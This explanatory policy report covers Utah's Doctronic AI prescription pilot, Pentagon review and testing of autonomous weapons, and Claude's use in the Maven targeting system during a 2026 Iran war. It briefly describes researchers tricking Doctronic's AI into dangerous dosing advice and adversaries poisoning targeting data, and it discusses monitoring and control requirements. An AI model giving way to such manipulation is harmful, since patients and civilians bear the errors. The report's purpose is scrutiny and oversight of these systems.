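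The 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted matter most in deciding whether to let the AI act alone, because in Phase 2 they would go straight to a pharmacy. They may not have been dangerous, since a doctor might only have wanted a recent blood test. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported, in an update about three months into the pilot, that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk." Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, although a patient who ends up in an emergency room may never tell Doctronic.

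The doctors worked for Doctronic and based their judgments on information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not notice. The doctors may also defer too readily to the AI's answer, a tendency called automation bias, which the American College of Physicians (2026) warned about in a letter on the pilot. To test for both problems, Doctronic could have some doctors interview patients themselves and decide before seeing the AI's answer. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should help if the evaluators can examine original conversations as well as the company's figures.

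Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That could spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but it could also make the AI approve requests it shouldn't. The earlier reviews would then be weaker evidence, because they tested a more cautious system. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

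The case for the pilot is that people are also harmed when they run out of medicine. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevent some of those deaths, that benefit could outweigh the harm from a small number of AI errors. But three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefits, and the agreement's benchmarks do not compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way. The pilot may therefore show that the AI agrees with doctors, but not whether it improves patients' health.

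### Objections from security researchers and doctors

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (March 2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had used fairly simple techniques to make Doctronic's AI give dangerous advice, including a tripled dose of an opioid. The state replied that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. This reply addresses the opioid example well but is less reassuring about someone who deliberately misleads the AI to get a drug on the list, because such a person is not a typical user.

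The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, challenged the pilot next. In an April 20 letter, 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending it immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. Patients who keep renewing without that judgment could spend years on a drug that no longer suits them.

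The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. This is a reasonable defense of Phase 1, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should later act without that review, which was the board's larger concern. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

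In June, the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable. It argued that the AI's agreement with doctors was not enough, because evaluators also need to know whether the AI misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. This position is narrower than the call for suspension and better justified, because it would let the supervised phase continue and produce some of the missing evidence.

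Outside scrutiny has already improved the pilot. Before launch, clinicians removed several risky drugs from the list but kept flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly objected to some of the remaining drugs, the office proposed dropping flecainide and adding safeguards for others. For example, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Publishing the full drug list made such corrections easier.

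### Who is responsible for a mistake

The state's waiver mainly protects Doctronic from action by the licensing division, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Under the waiver, the division also will not discipline doctors for relying on the AI if their only role is to have their names on its prescriptions and they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The waiver doesn't stop an injured patient from suing.

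That protection is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that a licensed doctor is accountable for every prescription and that licensing standards still apply in full. A doctor could be the official prescriber for thousands of renewals without reviewing most of them, and face no professional discipline when one goes wrong. The patient could still sue the doctor or the company. But in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

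Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements. The office now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such a policy.

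### Federal authority and other sandboxes

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. On the FDA's proposed grid, Phase 1 would probably count as action under supervision and Phase 3 as fully autonomous action. However, the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials say the pilot does not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical devices. If the FDA does not intervene, patients will depend mainly on the state's review.

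Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024, where companies and regulators work out together how to test AI medical devices. The first group of products included software to help write radiology reports. The work covered problems such as detecting statements an AI has made up and monitoring a product after sale, and the MHRA has published reports on it. Products in the Airlock still need the usual approval, so it exposes patients to less risk than Utah's waiver does, but it also produces less evidence about what happens when an AI makes decisions for real patients.

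Utah is moving on to harder tasks. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state approved three more pilots in October 2026, which could eventually let AI provide medicines and care plans without human review. One covers more refills and another pelvic floor therapy. In the third, an AI from Nolla Health will diagnose mild acne and issue first prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments, according to the office and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

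Diagnosing a patient is a bigger step than renewing another doctor's prescription, even though a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong blood thinner. Doctronic's published results cannot justify the move to diagnosis, because they cover only renewals and a doctor checked every one. The acne pilot will need its own evidence at each stage. The office has said that outside evaluators will also vet new proposals, a check that Doctronic's system did not undergo before launch.

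## Review and testing of autonomous weapons in the United States

The crew of a Patriot missile battery, the US Army's main defense against missiles and aircraft, may have less than ten seconds to decide whether an object on the screen is an enemy. The Patriot's software therefore tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and in 2003 it ran engagements largely automatically while the crew supervised.

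During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) reviewed the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. American units carried out 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

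The Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the defense secretary independent advice, still judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. The batteries shared too little information with other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone." The Patriot's automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

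The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged. The batteries shot down one coalition aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but real missiles were so rare that those shootdowns made up almost a fifth of all engagements. The sepsis alert has the same problem in a less extreme form. At that shootdown rate, testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights for a 95% chance of seeing a shootdown.

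### What the earlier tests had shown

Testers had seen the warning signs before the war. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot's software misclassified some of the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not reflect the findings. The friendly-identification system had also done badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

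The Army had assumed that crews would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody had tested this. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question, so the crews who fired were largely doing what the Army had taught them.

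Operational testing is supposed to expose this kind of weakness. Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its technical requirements, often with engineers at the controls. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions, against people playing an adaptive enemy. For the Patriot, that would mean a crew with typical training, a sky crowded with friendly aircraft and an opponent who jams the radios. Since no test range can supply 41,000 flights, testers would have to simulate most of the aircraft.

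The test crews' training matters as much as the test setting. In 2006 Hawley's team observed an operational test of Patriot software meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq. The test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, which made it hard to tell whether failures came from the software or the soldiers. Friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software to units took little account of the human performance problems, and a better test would not have helped much if the people approving the weapon could disregard the results.

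### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon assigns approval of some autonomous weapons to named senior officials. Its policy dates from 2012, and the current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sorts weapons by how independently they choose targets and what they are for, though it does not use the term "risk tier." The examples in the table are illustrative.

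| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, after which the weapon may track it and steer itself | A missile that homes in on the tank a soldier chose | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable | A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles | Not for certain defensive uses; otherwise yes |
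| Autonomous without such supervision | The weapon, once someone activates it | A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them | Yes, with one exemption for non-lethal weapons |

A weapon also counts as semi-autonomous if its operator chooses a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is not a specific target group. A soldier who tells a drone to attack "those four tanks" has selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any T-72 in the valley, the drone selects them.

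The defensive exemptions cover supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision extended this to systems that protect unmanned vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons or mines.

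The defensive exemptions are reasonable, since a ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot at a swarm of missiles. But a Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify too, because its intended target is a missile, which is equipment, even if the battery mistakenly hits an aircraft with two people inside. An exemption based on a weapon's intended target does not protect against mistaken identity. The directive still requires operational testing for such a system, as it does for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

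The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which could mean choosing the area and the type of target before launch. It does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 revision, complains that even Pentagon officials cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. A year later, a defense official repeated the claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Repeating this error makes it harder for the public to judge what any revision changes.

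### What the reviewers must see

A weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations. Three officials must approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The table summarizes the main things the U.S. Department of Defense expects them to verify.

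| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that trained operators can exercise it with the actual controls |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in use, data or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Results cover both, and show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
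| Training | The planned way of using the weapon takes account of people and objects that are not targets | Operators and commanders have training that explains the weapon's limits |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The review requires much more than a good test score. Patriot crews might have fared better if someone had been required to show three senior officials that the crews understood the software's limits.

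The directive sets no maximum error rate. The strength of evidence required depends on the harm an unintended attack could cause, and reviewers decide what is sufficient for each weapon. A single limit would make little sense for both a jammer and a missile, but without one, reviewers under pressure can accept weaker evidence without breaking a rule. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, and specific thresholds could address this problem. A separate department manual from December 2024 covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

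If there is an urgent military need, one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing requirements, which are in a different section. Congress addresses notification of waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### How a loitering munition would go through the process

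Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it dives into a target. In its first mode, a soldier watches the video and picks one rocket launcher as the target. If this were the only mode, the munition would be semi-autonomous, and the Army would document why it needed no senior review.

In the second mode, the soldier draws a box on a map, and the munition attacks any vehicle inside the box that it recognizes as a certain model of launcher. This mode makes the munition autonomous. The defensive exemptions don't apply because it is an attacking weapon, and it must still be reviewed even though it also has the first mode.

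Before formal development, the Army sends its request to the Pentagon's policy office. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners helps the three reviewers examine the design. They ask what happens if the munition finds no target within its 30 minutes of flight, because a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the commander's limits of time and place must stop or get input from the operator. They also ask what it does if a bus is parked beside the launcher.

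Engineers then build the munition and test whether it can tell launchers from other vehicles. In the operational test, regular soldiers operate it while another team plays the enemy. That team jams the munition's navigation, hides launchers under netting, sets out plywood decoys and drives civilian fuel trucks shaped much like the launchers through the box.

The Army can afford 30 live shots. A munition that picks the wrong vehicle once in 50 attacks has a 55% chance of getting through all 30 without a mistake, so a perfect result would prove little. For more evidence, the Army could mount the munition's sensor and software on an ordinary aircraft, fly it over 300 different scenes and record what it would have attacked. The same munition would have about a 0.2% chance of passing that test. But as in a hospital's shadow deployment, nobody has to act on the output, so the test wouldn't show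 whether a tired soldier draws the box in the wrong place.

If the munition passes the second review, the Army can field it, for example in a desert. If a commander later wants to use it in a forested country where the enemy disguises launchers as logging trucks, it must go through both reviews again, because a substantial change in the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures takes the weapon outside its original approval. A smaller software update does not require a new review, but testers must check that it has not damaged the safety features.

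Whether a change is "substantial" is a matter of judgment, and the Army has an incentive to call it minor. The process also depends on the weapon being classified as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous could act autonomously, and only policy prevents that use. The Army could likewise present its munition as a one-mode weapon and leave the second mode switched off. If a commander later needed that mode in a hurry, nobody would have reviewed it.

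Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* reports that no part of the department had attempted the senior review before the 2023 revision. CSIS, a Washington think tank, took this as a sign of how demanding the review was, but it is equally consistent with the services designing or labeling weapons to avoid it. The Pentagon has since declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon can easily justify keeping a weapon's weaknesses secret, but an enemy would seem to learn little from a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers.

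The munition's target list may also come from other software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after the president ordered a new revision, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran after reportedly outdated data labeled it a military facility. Tests of a munition's accuracy would not catch such an error, because they measure only whether it hits the coordinates it was given.

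### The overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was September 3, but the department does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to its rules.

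The department has moved faster on organization. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programs, with initial capability due by October 1, 2027. The command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, so it could generate many more requests for review, or strong pressure to avoid reviews.

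Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into hitting an ally's troops or civilians, hoping that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Testing against an active opponent should therefore include attempts to make the weapon hit the wrong target as well as attempts to make it miss.

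Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might kill their own troops, but that incentive has limits. The Army had the same incentive with the Patriot and still left a known fault in place. Despite his trust in the military, Horowitz favored a law that would put human judgment at the center of decisions to use force.

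The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write the Pentagon directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it alone. The draft would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets and to give operators a way to stop them. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

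The most useful provision for testing may be a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the munition locks on to a fuel truck and a soldier calls off the strike, nobody dies, and the incident may be forgotten unless it is recorded. Ten such reports from different units would reveal a pattern that could easily go unnoticed in 30 live shots. The House Armed Services Committee has separately proposed an AI incident reporting program and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Incident reporting would depend on soldiers being willing to admit their mistakes.

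### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee weapons testing and report on it to lawmakers. The office is independent of the services that buy the weapons. It approves the operational test plans for major programs and any others on its oversight list, and judges whether the results are good enough.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions and that its civilian staff fell from 106 to 30. The oversight list contained 173 programs in May 2025, and the office later removed 90 of them. Some had been canceled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.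 That leaves 83 of the original programs, or 2.8 per civilian employee, compared with 1.6 before the cuts. These figures exclude military staff.

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts. The remaining staff told GAO they had to oversee more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls." A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

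The warning about undocumented shortfalls is a forecast by people who had just lost most of their colleagues, and they might overstate their office's value. But the loss of capacity is clear from the numbers, and an auditor would struggle to find a shortfall that nobody documents. Testers of autonomous weapons also need to understand both machine learning and electronic warfare, and Breaking Defense reports that the office has gaps in electronic warfare expertise.

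The cuts could weaken independent oversight of cheap autonomous weapons. The invented munition must go through operational testing even if it is not on the oversight list, but in that case the Army can plan, run and grade the test without the independent office approving the plan. Staff also told GAO that the services might use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some testing requirements. The Senate's draft would give the office a larger role in checking autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

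### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's memo justified the cuts by cost and speed. The estimated saving was $300 million a year. An internal review had also found redundant and non-essential work in the office, which he said affected the department's ability to get the best weapons to troops quickly. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force also argued for speed, saying that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ..."

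Delaying a weapon to test it can lead to deaths. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, and a full operational test would take three months. Unless the soldiers have some other protection in the meantime, six more would die during the test, so the delay is justified only if the test can be expected to prevent more than six deaths. That might be true if the gun will operate beside a busy airfield, where a fault like the Patriot's could bring down a transport plane. It is less likely at a remote outpost with no friendly aircraft nearby.

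The argument for speed is strongest for defensive weapons, many of which the directive already exempts from senior review. It is weaker for the loitering munition, because soldiers can keep using the mode in which they pick the target while testing continues on the other mode. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. His point supports shorter, more frequent tests, which need at least as many testers.

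The Patriot's history also offers little support for testing less. The tests had already found the misclassifications, and the Army could have warned its crews without taking any battery out of service. The Defense Science Board recommended protecting aircraft with safe return corridors, which are set routes for flying home. A commander could take a similar precaution with the new counter-drone gun by fielding it first at one base with fixed flight paths while testers study every engagement. But the independent office now has far fewer people to analyze those engagements.

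## Language models on the Pentagon's classified networks

The Pentagon's senior review covers weapons, so it generally does not apply to software that proposes targets for people to approve. The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that American forces used in the 2026 war against Iran. It runs on classified networks, and its language features have relied on Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

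Although Maven is a private deployment, it had more than 50,000 users, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee.

### What a classified network protects

A classified network is a set of computers separated from the public internet and open only to people with the right clearance. For Maven, this makes it much harder for an enemy to read the target list or to search for a weakness in the model by asking it thousands of questions.

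A classified network does not make a model's answers correct. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of a 40-page file on a walled compound, and a note on page 31 records that part of the compound is now a school. If the model leaves out the note, the summary will be wrong even though the network is secure. The mistake is similar to leaving a penicillin allergy out of a patient's notes.

An enemy can also influence a model's answers without logging in. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Those sources can feed the model a drone's photograph of a plywood missile launcher, or a false radio message that an antenna picked up.

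Confining Maven also protects fewer people than confining a dosing aid to one ward. The limits restrict who can use Maven, but the people a mistake would kill are outside the network, and their number depends on how many strikes commanders order.

Confining models to classified networks also limited the choice of models. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on these networks, through a partnership announced in November 2024 by Palantir, the software company that builds Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" because connecting another model to a classified system takes so much work.

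### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. In the current system, image-recognition models box and label possible targets, and an analyst checks the labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. The language model answers questions about this material, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and helps draft possible courses of action.

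The best public evidence of Maven's benefits comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

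CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor, but neither figure supports the claim about rigor. Testing it would require comparing how many wrong targets officers approve with and without the software.

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84%. These figures describe earlier image recognition, not Claude, and newer versions may do much better. But a language model that summarized those detections perfectly would still have passed on their mistakes, so testers need results for the whole system as well as for each part.

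### The reported numbers from Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Stanley's testimony gives the official count of targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a slightly higher number of strikes and attributes almost all of them to Maven-supported operations.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Source |
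|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours | CSIS |
| Upwards of 13,000 | Targets struck within weeks | Stanley |
| 13,500 | American strikes | Foreign Policy In Focus |

The last two figures do not necessarily conflict, since a target may need more than one strike. The first works out to one target every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of these targets before the war, so officers may have had much longer to consider each one.

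Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. The Guardian also reported that the system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Stanley's statement does not mention Claude.

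The tests a model needs depend on how it is used. Testers need to check for omissions when a model summarizes files, and compare its rankings with those of experienced officers when it ranks targets. When a model helps assess legality, lawyers need to check its reasoning, including how it estimates harm to civilians.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ. He also said that AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. His assurance about human decisions is less reassuring if this speed leaves people less time to look for mistakes.

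Stanley told Congress that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million people. The campaign showed that Maven could handle a very large workload, but showing that it helps officers choose correctly would require knowing the share of targets that were wrong. Even at 99.9% accuracy, 13 of 13,000 targets would be wrong.

A fast supply of correct targets also does not guarantee that the war goes well. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials say the systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do. One of them, Steven Feldstein, argues that leaders mistook speed and scale for victory.

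### What inquiries have established about the school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the previously mentioned primary school in southeastern Iran, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026). Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that more than 120 children died. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

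American responsibility is fairly well established. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and identified outdated targeting data as a possible cause. Two people confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry indicated an American strike. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both attacks were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

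AI's role in the error has not been established. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that its sources held the same view. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes flaws in the military's databases and a missed note that the site was a school. KEYT, a California television station, quotes an official who said the failures went back years.

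Critics allege that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in the campaign, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The published evidence neither proves nor rules this out in the school strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. Retired general David Petraeus told a conference that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

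Even when a human is blamed for an error, the software may also be at fault. If a database lists a school as a naval base, a program can work as designed and quickly propose a strike on it, and an officer can approve the strike based on what the screen shows. Better software might have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public maps will flag such sites for human review. Software on a classified network cannot simply browse those maps, but Stanley reports that his office met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours, so this obstacle seems manageable.

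Testers could measure both effects by planting 200 outdated entries in a copy of the database, then counting how many the software flagged and how many of the unflagged ones officers approved.

An earlier campaign offers little evidence that AI targeting by itself reduces civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. The experiments did not involve Claude, and the rise could have had other causes, such as more frequent strikes.

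*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A narrower rule seems more practical, because switching off all of Maven during a war could endanger American troops. After the school strike, for example, commanders could have paused attacks on fixed sites with old records until someone had compared each site with recent images.

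### The January strategy

Seven weeks before the war, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race. It directs the department's AI office, the CDAO, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion." The strategy does not order every unit to switch by then, but officials who know that their superiors measure deployment speed will probably treat the 30 days as a deadline.

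The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements (the department's own rules, not acts of Congress). The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers," along with contracting and hiring. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department was "blowing up these barriers."

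The board cannot waive testing that a law requires, but many requirements for AI exist only as department policy. These include even Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Going only by the strategy's wording, the board might be able to waive that directive's testing rules.

Some barriers should be removed. If one military headquarters has already tested a model thoroughly, a second gains little by spending six months repeating the same security paperwork. The danger is that the board will also waive tests that nobody has run, as if they were duplicate paperwork.

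The strategy's measures of success make this more likely. They include deployment speed, usage, and "mission impact," but no error rate. An assistant that 10,000 officers consult every day would score well on usage even if one summary in 50 left out something vital. The strategy also calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity," but presents them as a remedy for ideological bias.

### What Memorandum 11 means by assurance

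On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new memorandum kept language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. It also ordered the overdue update of Directive 3000.09.

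The administration argues in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the memorandum speeds up adoption while ensuring that the systems are robust, steerable and controllable. The table paraphrases the memorandum's definitions of these terms and of reliability, and applies them to a hypothetical assistant that summarizes files on proposed targets.

| Term | Definition | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
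| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It summarizes 3,000 ordinary files without omitting a sign of civilian use |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions | It does the same with bad scans, Persian slang and reports planted by an enemy |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Officers tell it to put signs of civilian use first, and it does so every time |
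| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes, and correct it as needed | Supervisors can see which records it used and return to an earlier model |

These definitions are useful because testers can turn each into a trial, but they set no numerical thresholds. "As required" means little until someone writes the requirement, and the definition of robustness specifies only "a level of performance."

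They also might not catch the error behind the school strike. An assistant that faithfully summarized an outdated file could be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and still describe a school as a naval base. The department also needs to test whether the records are accurate.

The memorandum's assurance clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Meeting this requirement would not show that the system's answers are good.

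Control over changes does help testers, because a fixed version means that the model officers use is the one testers examined.

The clause can also keep a known fault in place. If a vendor discovered that its model sometimes swaps two digits in map coordinates, it would need approval for a material fix. An hour's delay would do little harm, but three weeks in wartime could be fatal. The memorandum sets no time limit for approval, so contracts should include an emergency procedure.

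Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticize the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to that work. The first criticism is only partly right, because the memorandum orders named officials to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and to submit standard test methods, within 120 days. But no single office has to certify that a given model is ready. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deployment deadline to the memorandum, but the 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum only asks for models "without delay."

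### Who may limit or change the model

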